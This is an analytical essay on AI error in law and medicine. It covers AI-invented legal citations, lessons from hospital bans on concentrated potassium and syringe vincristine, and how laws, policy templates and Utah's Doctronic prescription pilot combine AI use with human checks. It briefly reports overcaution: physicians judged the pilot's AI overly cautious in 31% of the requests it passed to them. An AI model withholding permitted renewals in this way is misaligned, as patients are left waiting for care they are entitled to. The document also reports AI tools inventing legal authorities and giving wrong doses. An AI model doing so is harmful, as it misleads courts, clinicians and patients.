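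Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It grew from 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, who know how to check one.

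The number of cases has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow. These four figures and the 712 add up to only 2,102, so Charlotin has presumably kept finding older cases. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, which would mean that lawyers have fewer invented cases to catch, not that they have become better at catching them.

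The database can't show how often lawyers skip the check, because it includes only cases that a court noticed and discussed. Nobody has counted the filings in which a lawyer looked up every citation and deleted the false ones. Charlotin doesn't think the total is very large, all things considered, and that may be right given how many lawyers now use AI. Still, several hundred lawyers failed to do a check that takes a minute, even though their own reputations were at stake.

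Some had probably trusted someone else to do the checking. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility. The database also attributes two invented cases in Georgia to both a prosecutor and a judge, and the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order.

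Others may not have checked because they trusted the software. Several entries from April 2026 name a specialised legal research product as the AI tool. Such products search real legal sources before they answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found they still made things up 17% to 33% of the time.

Telling lawyers to check has not been enough. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Hospitals had much the same experience with written policies on double-checking.

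A court could instead make the check automatic. The organisation behind the free lookup tool also offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million known ones, and a court's filing system could run it before accepting a document. That would be close to a forcing function. The court would need to make an exception for real cases missing from the collection, perhaps by letting the lawyer attach a copy. The software also would not catch a real case cited for a point the case doesn't make, which, as Hicks says, requires a careful reading.

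## What a ban achieves and what it costs

Hospitals have already banned two practices that kept killing patients despite warnings. They removed concentrated potassium chloride from most wards, and they moved vincristine, a cancer drug, from syringes to infusion bags. Patients still get both drugs, but staff can no longer easily pick up the dangerous form by mistake.

### Potassium chloride

Potassium chloride treats dangerously low blood potassium. It has to go into the vein slowly and well diluted, because the concentrate can stop the heart. *Keep close tabs on your KCl* (1998), an article for hospital staff, puts accidental deaths from the drug in the United States at five to ten a year. In Britain, BBC News reported that a pilot study by the National Patient Safety Agency had found 31 mistakes with the drug and three deaths.

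The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High Risk Medication Alert* (2003) describes how these mistakes happen. In one hospital, someone who meant to flush the tube in a patient's hand with salt water took an ampoule of potassium chloride from the cupboard by mistake, and the patient died. Other staff picked up potassium instead of frusemide, a drug that makes patients pass more urine, because the two are so often given together. Others added potassium to a running drip without mixing it. The alert identifies ward stocks of the ampoules as a common cause of all these errors.

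In July 2002, the British agency gave hospitals in England and Wales until the end of October to remove the concentrate from general wards and use ready-diluted solutions. Intensive care units and similar departments could keep it in a locked cupboard if staff recorded every use and a second person signed.

Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, inspected 207 wards and departments in 20 trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, in the three months after the deadline. Of the 125 that had no permission to hold the concentrate, five had some, so 96% complied. Only one of the five was a general ward. The paper's figure of 98% also counts the departments that had permission.

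Only 30% of the junior doctors in the study had heard of the alert. This hardly mattered, because the ampoules were not in the cupboard, so the doctors could not pick one up.

Departments complied less well with the record-keeping requirements. The researchers found recording errors in 20 departments. Presumably nearly all of these were among the 87 that held the concentrate, so roughly a fifth of those 87 had failed to record or countersign a dose properly. Staff in one intensive care unit refused to sign the register, saying they had no time. The trusts had about six weeks' notice of the inspection, so compliance with both parts of the alert may normally have been lower.

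Lankshear and colleagues did not measure deaths. The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States, where the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has had standards since 2003 for keeping the concentrate out of patient areas. In 2021 ISMP reported an accidental death from undiluted potassium, the first in 14 years according to *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!* At the old rate of five to ten deaths a year, 70 to 140 people would have died in that time. Hospitals report to ISMP voluntarily, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but underreporting is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

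The 2021 death happened even though the hospital kept its vials only in the pharmacy. While staff were trying to resuscitate a patient, a pharmacist asked for a vial, the pharmacy sent one, and after a series of misunderstandings someone injected it undiluted.

Pharmacies can also mistake potassium for another drug. CBS News' *Drug mix-up at Nashville hospital causes complications in 4 patients* (2026) reports that four joint replacement patients received potassium instead of a pain drug in August 2026. State investigators found pharmacy errors and several systemic failures, according to Kraus's *State investigation into drug mix-up at Nashville hospital pharmacy* (2026). A nurse quoted in MDLinx's *A catastrophic drug mix-up exposes a medication safety question docs can't ignore* (2026) points out that most medicines are clear liquids, so whoever gives the dose has to trust the pharmacy's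 label. If the concentrate stays in the pharmacy, fewer people can mix it up, but one mix-up there can reach several patients.

The ban caused other problems. None of the 20 British trusts had an all-night pharmacy, and some staff complained to Lankshear and colleagues that the concentrate was hard to get at night. One pharmacist had waited three months for ready-diluted bags. Some hospitals brought in stronger ready-made solutions that their doctors had never used, and a consultant injected one of these straight into a vein. Some patients also need the concentrate itself. A government minister told Parliament that procedures such as heart bypass surgery require it (Hansard, 2004).

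These costs depend a lot on what replaces the banned item. A Californian hospital that removed its vials more than a decade earlier had a pharmacy preparing infusions around the clock. In their letter *Potassium, Epi Removed to Prevent Accidental Misuse* (1990), the doctors Brauer and Rendell-Baker write that they could find no situation in which staff would need the concentrate immediately. EAHP (2025), the European association of hospital pharmacists, describes a hospital where ready-diluted bags cut the use of ampoules from about 30,000 a year to 1,600. The newborn and children's wards there still have ampoules because their patients need individual amounts that no ready-made bag provides.

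### Vincristine

Doctors give the cancer drug vincristine into a vein. If someone injects it into the fluid around the spinal cord, it causes a painful, spreading paralysis and nearly always kills the patient. The mistake is easy to make because the same patient often needs another cancer drug, such as methotrexate, injected into the spinal fluid with a syringe. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices counts more than 140 known deaths from this mistake.

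Warning labels did not prevent these deaths. The Joint Commission's *Eliminating vincristine administration events* (2017) notes that pharmacies send the drug out with explicit warnings, but that the warning may not reach the syringe. CancerNetwork describes 12 cases in American databases, only three of which were caught before the drug reached the patient.

The remedy was to dilute the drug in a small infusion bag, for example 25 mL for a child or 50 mL for an adult. This is too much liquid to inject into the spine, and the bag makes the injection mechanically difficult. A doctor who picks up the wrong drug would therefore probably discover the mistake when trying to inject it.

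ISMP began recommending bags for vincristine in 2001, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not remove syringes from the drug's instructions until 2020. By 2021, 94% of the hospitals in an ISMP survey said they always used bags. ISMP knows of no case in which anyone gave vincristine from a bag into the spine. Hospitals may not have reported every case, but a bag is a physical barrier to spinal injection, which makes the absence of known cases much easier to believe than it would be for a new label.

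The change had only small drawbacks. In an international survey from 2015, 31.1% of cancer centres still used syringes, mostly because a syringe is quicker and because their pharmacists worried that the drug would leak out of the vein during an infusion. Leaks turned out to be very rare. Every patient who needs vincristine can still have it, because the ban applies only to a container.

### A written ban is weaker than a double check

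Safety specialists rank measures by how little they depend on people's attention and memory. ISMP's ranking, which hospitals widely use, goes roughly as follows, with the strongest measures first:

| Rank | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forcing functions and constraints | No potassium ampoules on the ward |
| 2 | Automation | A program that calculates the dose |
| 3 | Standardisation | One approved opioid conversion table |
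| 4 | Checklists and double checks | A second nurse recalculates the dose |
| 5 | Rules and policies | A notice forbidding staff to ask chatbots for doses |
| 6 | Education | A course on AI errors |

A ban can therefore be at the top of the list or near the bottom. A ban that exists only in a policy document ranks below a double check, even though people tend to think of a ban as stricter than checking.

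The ranking rests more on experience and expert judgement than on trials, and it won't hold in every case. Staff can bypass a badly designed constraint, as some nurses do when they run smart pumps without the drug library. But the results of the potassium alert fit the ranking well. Removing the ampoules worked almost everywhere, while the instruction to sign for each dose failed in about a fifth of the departments it applied to. At the Sydney children's hospital, the policy requiring independent double checks failed 99% of the time.

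### Could a hospital build a ban on AI dosing?

A hospital can't remove language models from its wards the way it removed the ampoules, because staff have chatbots on their phones. An order for 7.5 mL looks the same whether the number came from a chatbot, a textbook or memory. A ban on asking chatbots for doses can therefore only be a written rule, and the hospital has no good way to check whether staff follow it.

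But the hospital controls its own software. It can switch off any dosing assistant in the record system and make the ordering system accept doses only from a validated calculator. A doctor who had asked a chatbot about the feverish child would then still have to enter the child's weight and choose a dosing rule, and the calculator would work out the dose again.

This works much like the vincristine bag, because a doctor could still get a dose from a chatbot but would have nowhere to enter it. The doctor might also have got the 15 mg/kg rule from the chatbot, so the calculator should offer only approved rules for each drug.

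AI companies can also build refusals into their models, but a user can try another model. In Suppan's test, for example, Gemini usually declined to give a dose, but ChatGPT usually gave one.

A ban on AI would probably also be less popular than the potassium ban. Lankshear and colleagues say that ban succeeded partly because health professionals already agreed with its aim, and because it needed no new skills and little money. The only opposition came from intensive care staff, who regularly used the concentrate and lost time to the new procedures. Far more people would lose time if a hospital banned AI from a task that staff had already handed over to it.

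### Rules and case-by-case judgement

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people may not do, from standards, which leave more of that decision to whoever judges the case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write, because someone has to settle its content beforehand, but a standard takes more work each time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often.

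Suppose a hospital committee needs 40 hours to write a rule about which doses AI may produce, and without the rule, staff would spend three minutes per dose deciding whether AI may produce it. The rule starts saving time after 800 doses (40 × 60 ÷ 3), which a large hospital might give in half a day.

A ban on using AI to calculate insulin doses also leaves much less room for argument than a policy that allows AI "where appropriate". Under the looser policy, a tired doctor can nearly always find a reason why using AI is appropriate.

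The main drawback of a simple rule is that it forbids safe cases along with dangerous ones. Kaplow pointed out that the rule's simplicity causes this, since a rule can have detailed exceptions. But every exception takes work to write and learn, and people may apply it unevenly. The potassium alert let trusts decide which specialist departments needed the concentrate, and the number of authorised departments in the large trusts ranged from 5 to 27.

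Checked use is closer to a standard than to a rule, because a reviewer judges each dose. It is better than a ban when reviewers judge well, since they can approve the safe doses and stop the unsafe ones. If reviewers miss most of the errors, a ban may be better, even though it also blocks some safe doses.

### "Staff will use it anyway"

In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) argue that a complete ban is probably impractical and may lead people to use AI secretly, without supervision. They borrow harm reduction from public health, where needle exchanges, for example, reduce HIV infections among people who inject drugs without first requiring them to stop. For AI, they recommend teaching people about its limits, setting clear rules for different levels of risk, and requiring clinicians to verify its output.

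The claim that bans backfire is an argument rather than a measured result, and the surveys that people cite for it are weaker than they look. In *The Case for a Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy in Urgent Care*, Ayers (2025) writes that the evidence suggests bans backfire. The paper reports that 78% of AI users bring their own AI tools to work, a figure from a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn, and that over half of generative AI use at work happens without formal approval, a figure from 2023 research by Salesforce. Both are surveys of workers in general rather than clinicians, and all three companies sell AI products.

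Neither figure measures the effect of a ban. Many employers had no policy, so people who used a tool without formal approval were not necessarily using a forbidden one. Showing that bans backfire would require comparing similar workplaces with and without a ban. The surveys do show that many people will use AI without waiting for permission, so some would probably ignore a ban too.

A ban can still do some good if some people ignore it. Take the invented hospital from the first section, where 2% of doses are wrong under a ban and 2.5% are wrong under checked use. Suppose that some staff secretly use AI despite the ban and accept whatever it gives them, so that 5% of those doses are wrong. If they produce a share *k* of all doses this way, the ban leaves

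2% × (1 − *k*) + 5% × *k*

of doses wrong. This reaches 2.5% when *k* is one in six. With less secret use than that, the ban is still safer, and with more it is worse. A real hospital would find *k* very hard to measure, because people hide what they are not allowed to do.

The comparison with needle exchanges is also imperfect. People who inject drugs bear much of the risk themselves, whereas a doctor who uses a chatbot puts the patient at risk, and the patient may not know about it. Harm reduction fits better when patients or parents ask the chatbot themselves, since no hospital can stop them.

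Moëll and Sand Aronsson also depend on verification, which is the weak point of checked use. In one of their invented examples, an AI-written discharge summary lists a drug that the patient has stopped taking, a rushed doctor skims and signs it, and the patient ends up back in hospital.

Neither paper really opposes banning AI from particular tasks. Moëll and Sand Aronsson object to a "purely prohibitive approach", and Ayers gives diagnosis and prescribing as examples of uses a policy might prohibit. The best reply to the objection is to offer staff something better than the chatbot. Potassium bans depended on a supply of ready-diluted bags, and a pharmacist warned Lankshear and colleagues that without that supply "people will go back". A doctor with a fast, approved dose calculator on the screen has much less reason to consult a chatbot on a phone.

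### "The human alternative may be worse"

This objection is strongest when the expected harm from AI is lower than the expected harm from people. The potassium ban avoided most of this problem because ready-diluted bags gave most patients the same treatment more safely. Vincristine patients lost only a little time. A ban on AI dosing that sends staff back to mental arithmetic provides no safer substitute, so a hospital that bans AI should also improve the human process, for instance by using scales locked to kilograms.

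A hospital could also forbid AI to propose a dose but let it comment on doses that people have chosen. The Kenyan clinics used their AI in roughly this way, with good and bad results. Clinicians would work out an answer first, and the AI could still flag some human mistakes. Its comments could also lead a clinician to abandon a correct dose, so it would be safer to let the AI prompt a recalculation but not suggest a number.

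### "The rule will go out of date"

Concentrated potassium is as dangerous now as it was in 2002, so nobody has had a reason to lift the ban. Language models, however, change every few months. In DoseBench, OpenAI's newer models approved far fewer prohibited doses than GPT-4o-mini did. A ban based on GPT-4o-mini's results could be too strict for the newer models, and stronger models would probably do even better.

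Medicine is slow to change its rules. ISMP first recommended vincristine bags nineteen years before the drug's official instructions changed. If hospitals took as long to lift a ban on AI dosing, patients could go without safer dosing for most of that time.

A rule can also become too lenient when products change. NCC MERP, an American council on medication errors, reports that three infants died after someone mistakenly used potassium concentrate to dilute heparin, a drug that prevents clots. American standards later required a black cap with the words "Must Be Diluted" on glass containers of the concentrate. Then the concentrate became available in plastic bags, which have no cap. Similarly, a policy against "chatbots" might not cover an AI agent that reads the record and fills in the order by itself. It would be better for the policy to describe the forbidden step rather than the product,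 for example by forbidding an AI to calculate a dose.

A hospital need not wait for better models before it makes a rule, but the rule should be narrow and easy to change.

### Forbidding a method

The vincristine ban prohibited a method of giving the drug but still allowed the treatment. A hospital could similarly forbid AI to do dosing arithmetic unaided but still allow it to calculate doses with tools.

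Such a ban would have few drawbacks where calculators exist, and the ordering system could enforce it. The main drawback is that people would still have to work out the doses that no calculator covers. The benefit is limited too, because probably few of a strong model's errors are now in the arithmetic. A hospital might reasonably adopt this ban first, but the main risk would remain.

### Forbidding the most dangerous drugs

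Another option is to ban AI only from dosing drugs such as opioids, insulin and chemotherapy, where an error can kill. Health services already restrict where concentrated potassium is kept. In New South Wales, the Clinical Excellence Commission's *High-risk medicines standard* bans ampoules of it from resuscitation trolleys and allows them on wards only in areas that a hospital committee has approved.

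It sounds obvious that the most dangerous drugs should come first, but danger alone is not a reason to prefer people. In the invented comparison of expected harm, 40 errors per 10,000 doses got through with AI and 68 with people. Suppose that 500 of the doses are of dangerous drugs and that each error with these does 40 units of harm:

AI: 500 × 0.40% × 40 = 80 units

People: 500 × 0.68% × 40 = 136 units

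Banning the AI from these drugs would add 56 units of harm. A drug's danger multiplies the harm from both kinds of error, so if the AI makes fewer errors, the ban adds the most harm for the most dangerous drugs.

There are still two good arguments for such a ban. The first is that hospitals can give 500 doses far more attention than 10,000. If a specialist pharmacist worked out each of the 500 and a colleague independently did the same, they might let through fewer errors than the AI's two. The ban would then be safer, though a hospital could never spare the staff time to do this for every dose.

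The second argument for a ban is uncertainty about the AI's error rate, which nobody has measured well for most of these drugs. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three matters much more for chemotherapy than for paracetamol, so a hospital could sensibly keep AI away from the dangerous drugs while it collects evidence on the others. This argument supports a temporary ban, since better evidence would remove the uncertainty.

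### Review dates and tests

A review date prompts the hospital to reconsider the ban, but the hospital must also decide what happens if the review is missed. If the ban lapses automatically, AI chemotherapy dosing could be allowed because a busy committee missed a meeting, whereas automatic renewal could keep a harmful ban in place for years. For drugs that can kill, the ban should probably continue, with a named person required to explain any delay.

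If the hospital states a test for lifting the ban, reviewers have a definite question to decide. The hospital could announce, for example, that it will lift the ban if the AI makes seriously wrong recommendations for fewer than one dose in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error, because when a system makes no serious errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/*n*.

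Even a good system would often fail that test. An AI whose true rate of serious errors is one in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of making none in 3,000 cases. With 10,000 cases, the hospital could allow up to four serious errors at the same level of confidence, and this AI would pass about three times in four.

A hospital can collect the cases without putting any patient at risk. The AI would produce doses that no clinician sees while people go on dosing as usual, and pharmacists would later examine the doses on which the two disagreed. This would also show how often people and AI go wrong with the same patients, a comparison missing from most of the research. Pharmacists would have to examine some of the matching doses as well, because both would be wrong if the recorded weight was wrong. The hospital would still need to plant errors to find out how many of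 the AI's mistakes its reviewers catch.

The test should apply to a particular version of the AI. Moëll and Sand Aronsson note that people using a model through a chat window often can't tell which version they have, and that an update can make the model worse. A hospital that lifts its ban for one version should therefore require a new test before switching to another, or at least a shorter test on the kinds of cases the old version did worst on.

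Someone also has to keep checking that a ban is working. Lankshear and colleagues suggested random inspections every year, because potassium ampoules could gradually return to the wards through orders for individual patients. Chatbot use is harder to detect than ampoules, but a hospital could survey staff anonymously about where they get dose figures. If many of them mention a chatbot, the approved calculator probably needs improving.

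## How laws and hospital policies draw the line

Existing rules on AI in medicine mostly ban some tasks and require a human check on others. They differ in which tasks they ban and in what they require of the person who checks.

### Two template policies

JUCM's *Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), a template for American urgent care centres, forbids staff to use AI to diagnose, prescribe or generate treatment plans, with no exception for clinician review. Staff may use AI for less risky work, such as summarising research, if they verify the output.

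Even this short ban leaves room for argument about doses. A doctor who has already chosen paracetamol at 15 mg/kg might ask a chatbot only for the volume, and could argue that this is arithmetic, not prescribing. The policy also covers only ad hoc use of tools such as ChatGPT, not AI that a vendor has built into the clinic's software. A clinic could more easily enforce a ban on built-in AI, because it controls its own software but not its doctors' phones.

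*The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), from the Kansas Health Institute, consists largely of boxes for a hospital to tick. It restricts AI from issuing prescriptions or treatment orders without an attending physician's review and approval. This is therefore checked use, since AI may propose a dose, but a physician must approve it.

However, this restriction appears in a list of uses prohibited "without specific approval", so a hospital could read it as permission to approve an AI that prescribes with no physician involved. The institute probably didn't intend that, because the template also requires a licensed clinician to review every output of a high-risk tool. A hospital that adopts the template should reword the restriction.

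The template does forbid clinicians to use a personal chatbot subscription for high-risk work, however carefully they check the answer. This would apply even to a doctor who typed in only "12 kg, 15 mg/kg, 120 mg in 5 mL", which doesn't identify the child. If a tool starts to influence clinical decisions or becomes more automated, the template requires the hospital to move it to the higher risk tier and meet that tier's requirements before anyone continues using it.

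The two templates set different requirements for the person checking AI output. JUCM's template requires staff to verify the output against authoritative sources but does not specify who is qualified. The Kansas template offers a rule that only staff who can do a high-risk clinical task unaided may use AI for it. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) explains that clinicians who can't evaluate a task themselves may be unable to oversee the AI properly. For example, a trainee should be able to read a basic chest X-ray before relying on AI for help with one.

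But hospitals don't have to tick that box. The companion recommends a vaguer minimum: staff must complete training, use approved tools and not let AI replace basic clinical competence. That wouldn't clearly stop a doctor from approving an opioid conversion they couldn't have done themselves.

The Kansas template also includes a sentence that hospitals can adapt for the medical record, stating that the physician made the decision independently and that the AI's output was one input among several. A doctor could paste in this sentence whether they had worked out the dose first or only glanced at "7.5 mL" and clicked "approve". The record would be more informative if it showed whether the doctor entered a dose before seeing the AI's.

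### Software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Whether AI dosing software counts as a device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the FDA's control, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

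1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the readings from a continuous glucose sensor.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not direct treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

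The fourth criterion makes human checking a condition of the exemption. "Independently" has a weaker meaning here than in nursing research. The clinician must reach their own judgement but can see the software's recommendation first, which can influence their review.

To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, describe in plain language how it works and how they tested it, and have the software flag missing or unexpected data. Showing the inputs could help a doctor notice a weight recorded in pounds. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

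The third criterion leaves it unclear whether software that recommends a single dose is exempt. Software that gives one specific treatment instruction normally fails this criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For the 12 kg child, the usual range of 10–15 mg/kg allows 5 to 7.5 mL. A tool that displayed this range would probably fit the exemption better than one that displayed only 7.5 mL.

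The FDA is much stricter about urgent decisions. It considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation, so software intended for such decisions counts as a medical device no matter how fully it explains its recommendations. Examples include a program that shows patients how much insulin to take before a meal and one that recommends an antidote for digoxin poisoning.

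In the January 2026 revision, the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth. Software still has to meet all four criteria, and the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach stayed the same. Covington also points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A dose during resuscitation clearly is, but an opioid conversion that a patient needs the same afternoon might not be.

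The test also depends on the software's intended use, not the reviewer's workload. A pharmacist with a long queue may not have time to review each order properly, even if none is urgent.

Software classified as a device can still be used, but the developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective, as the makers of automated insulin systems did. It seems sensible that the law can require evidence about the software itself when nobody can be expected to check it in time. The exemption is weaker, because software avoids FDA review partly because clinicians are able to check it, yet the developer doesn't have to show that they catch its errors.

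The rules for generative AI medical devices may change. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the devices' risks and monitor them after release. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Both criteria are useful, but two devices that wait for a doctor's approval can still differ greatly in how many of their errors the doctor catches.

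### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright and requires human oversight of others. Article 5 bans, among other things, social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

None of these bans concerns drug dosing, and they mostly rest on different reasons than a dosing ban would. Social scoring is illegal even when the score is accurate, because legislators objected to the practice itself, and having a person check the score would not make it acceptable. Nobody objects to the purpose of dosing, and the case for a ban there depends on how many errors get through.

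Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. Under the Act as adopted, these would include most AI dosing software, because European law generally treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, reject it or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

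Awareness of automation bias is a modest thing to require, since wrong advice from ChatGPT misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI critically.

The Act's most demanding human check applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. Both people start from the match the AI proposed, so each check is primed and the two together are not an independent double check. Two faces that look alike to one person will also probably look alike to the other. A better design might show each person several similar faces without revealing which one the AI chose.

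Under the original Act, the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A hospital should check the current consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

### Illinois bans AI therapy

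In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 each time. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and some supporting tasks, such as preparing notes.

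The law also allows AI to draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. A therapist can read a plan before it affects the client, whereas a chatbot's reply, which the law forbids, reaches the client before anyone can check it. The legislators may have had other reasons for the distinction.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah, by contrast, began a one-year pilot in January 2026 in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah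 waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, such as strong opioids. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company chose 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, and excluded all injected drugs, such as ordinary insulin.

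These limits exclude some of the drugs for which a mistake is most likely to be fatal. They also exclude dose calculation, so the pilot can't show how safely AI would do it. The AI has to notice when a patient shouldn't continue as before, for example because their kidney function has worsened since the last prescription.

In the first phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third it will check random samples. Early coverage, including Medical Economics (2026), gave the impression that the AI could already approve some renewals without a physician signing off, but that is planned only for the later phases. Sampling can show how often the AI goes wrong, but even if reviewers spotted every error in a 10% sample, about 90% of the wrong renewals would reach patients unchecked.

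In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after it began. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation. That is a fair answer for the first phase but not for the later ones. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

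Doctronic's results for the first five months look good. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When a physician wanted more information before approving, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to physicians. They considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of those requests.

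The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. Second physicians saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have them review some renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review.

The physicians also based their judgement on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the AI and both physicians could approve the renewal, a shared-cause error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. Such access would give the AI and the reviewers another source, though records can be wrong too.

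About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst in the cases where its AI and clinicians disagreed. This is mildly reassuring, but patients who get an unsuitable renewal may never find out. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

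Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, since physicians found many of its refusals too cautious. That would be convenient for patients, but the system would probably also approve more renewals that it shouldn't. The 91% agreement was measured before any such change, so the company would need to measure it again afterwards.

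Utah is already extending the idea to other companies. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) names August AI and Nolla Health, whose plans include first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because someone has to choose the drug and the dose.

### Does anyone have to measure the check?

All of these rules rely on a person to catch at least some of the AI's errors, but what they require anyone to measure or report is mostly something else:

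| Rule | What someone has to measure or report |
|---|---|
| JUCM template | Incidents, such as unsafe output |
| Kansas Health Institute template | Incidents; optionally, how often clinicians respond to alerts and when they override them |
| FDA guidance on exempt software | Sometimes, whether users can understand the basis of a recommendation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's accuracy, and serious incidents |
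| Illinois law | Nothing about how well therapists review AI drafts |
| Utah agreement | How often physicians agree with the AI, complaints, and any harm the company learns of |

None of them requires anyone to measure the detection rate. Override counts, for example, show how often clinicians rejected an alert but not how often they were right to. The Kansas template also lets clinicians override an alert without giving a reason, which makes it easier for them to disagree with the AI but harder for the hospital to learn from the disagreement.

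Utah comes closest, because its agreement requires monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the AI. But the agreement rate mixes the AI's accuracy with the reviewers' vigilance. If *a* is again the AI's error rate and *d*ₐ the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *s* is now the share of correct recommendations they reject, then

agreement rate = 1 − *a* × *d*ₐ − (1 − *a*) × *s*.

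Very different situations can produce the 91% that Doctronic reported. These three are invented:

| AI recommendations that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Correct recommendations rejected | Agreement | Wrong renewals approved, as a share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None to catch | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 91% | 1% |
| 18% | 50% | 0% | 91% | 9% |

Worse, agreement with the AI goes up when reviewers get careless. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers who used to catch 90% of its errors now catch only 30%, agreement rises from 91% to 97%. A state that treated high agreement as a reason to reduce human review could therefore reduce it because reviewers were missing more errors.

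Utah could fix this without a new law. The agreement lets the state's AI office demand more information from Doctronic and impose more safeguards. The office could submit renewal requests for fictional patients whose prescriptions nobody should renew, then count how many the AI recommends renewing and how many of those the physicians stop.

### Who is liable when the check fails?

Under both templates, clinicians remain fully responsible for decisions they make with AI. The Kansas template adds that a clinician who signs an AI-drafted note accepts full professional and legal accountability for it. Therapists in Illinois also remain fully responsible for any AI they use. A hospital's policy can't determine the outcome of a lawsuit, though, and an injured patient may also be able to sue the hospital or the developer.

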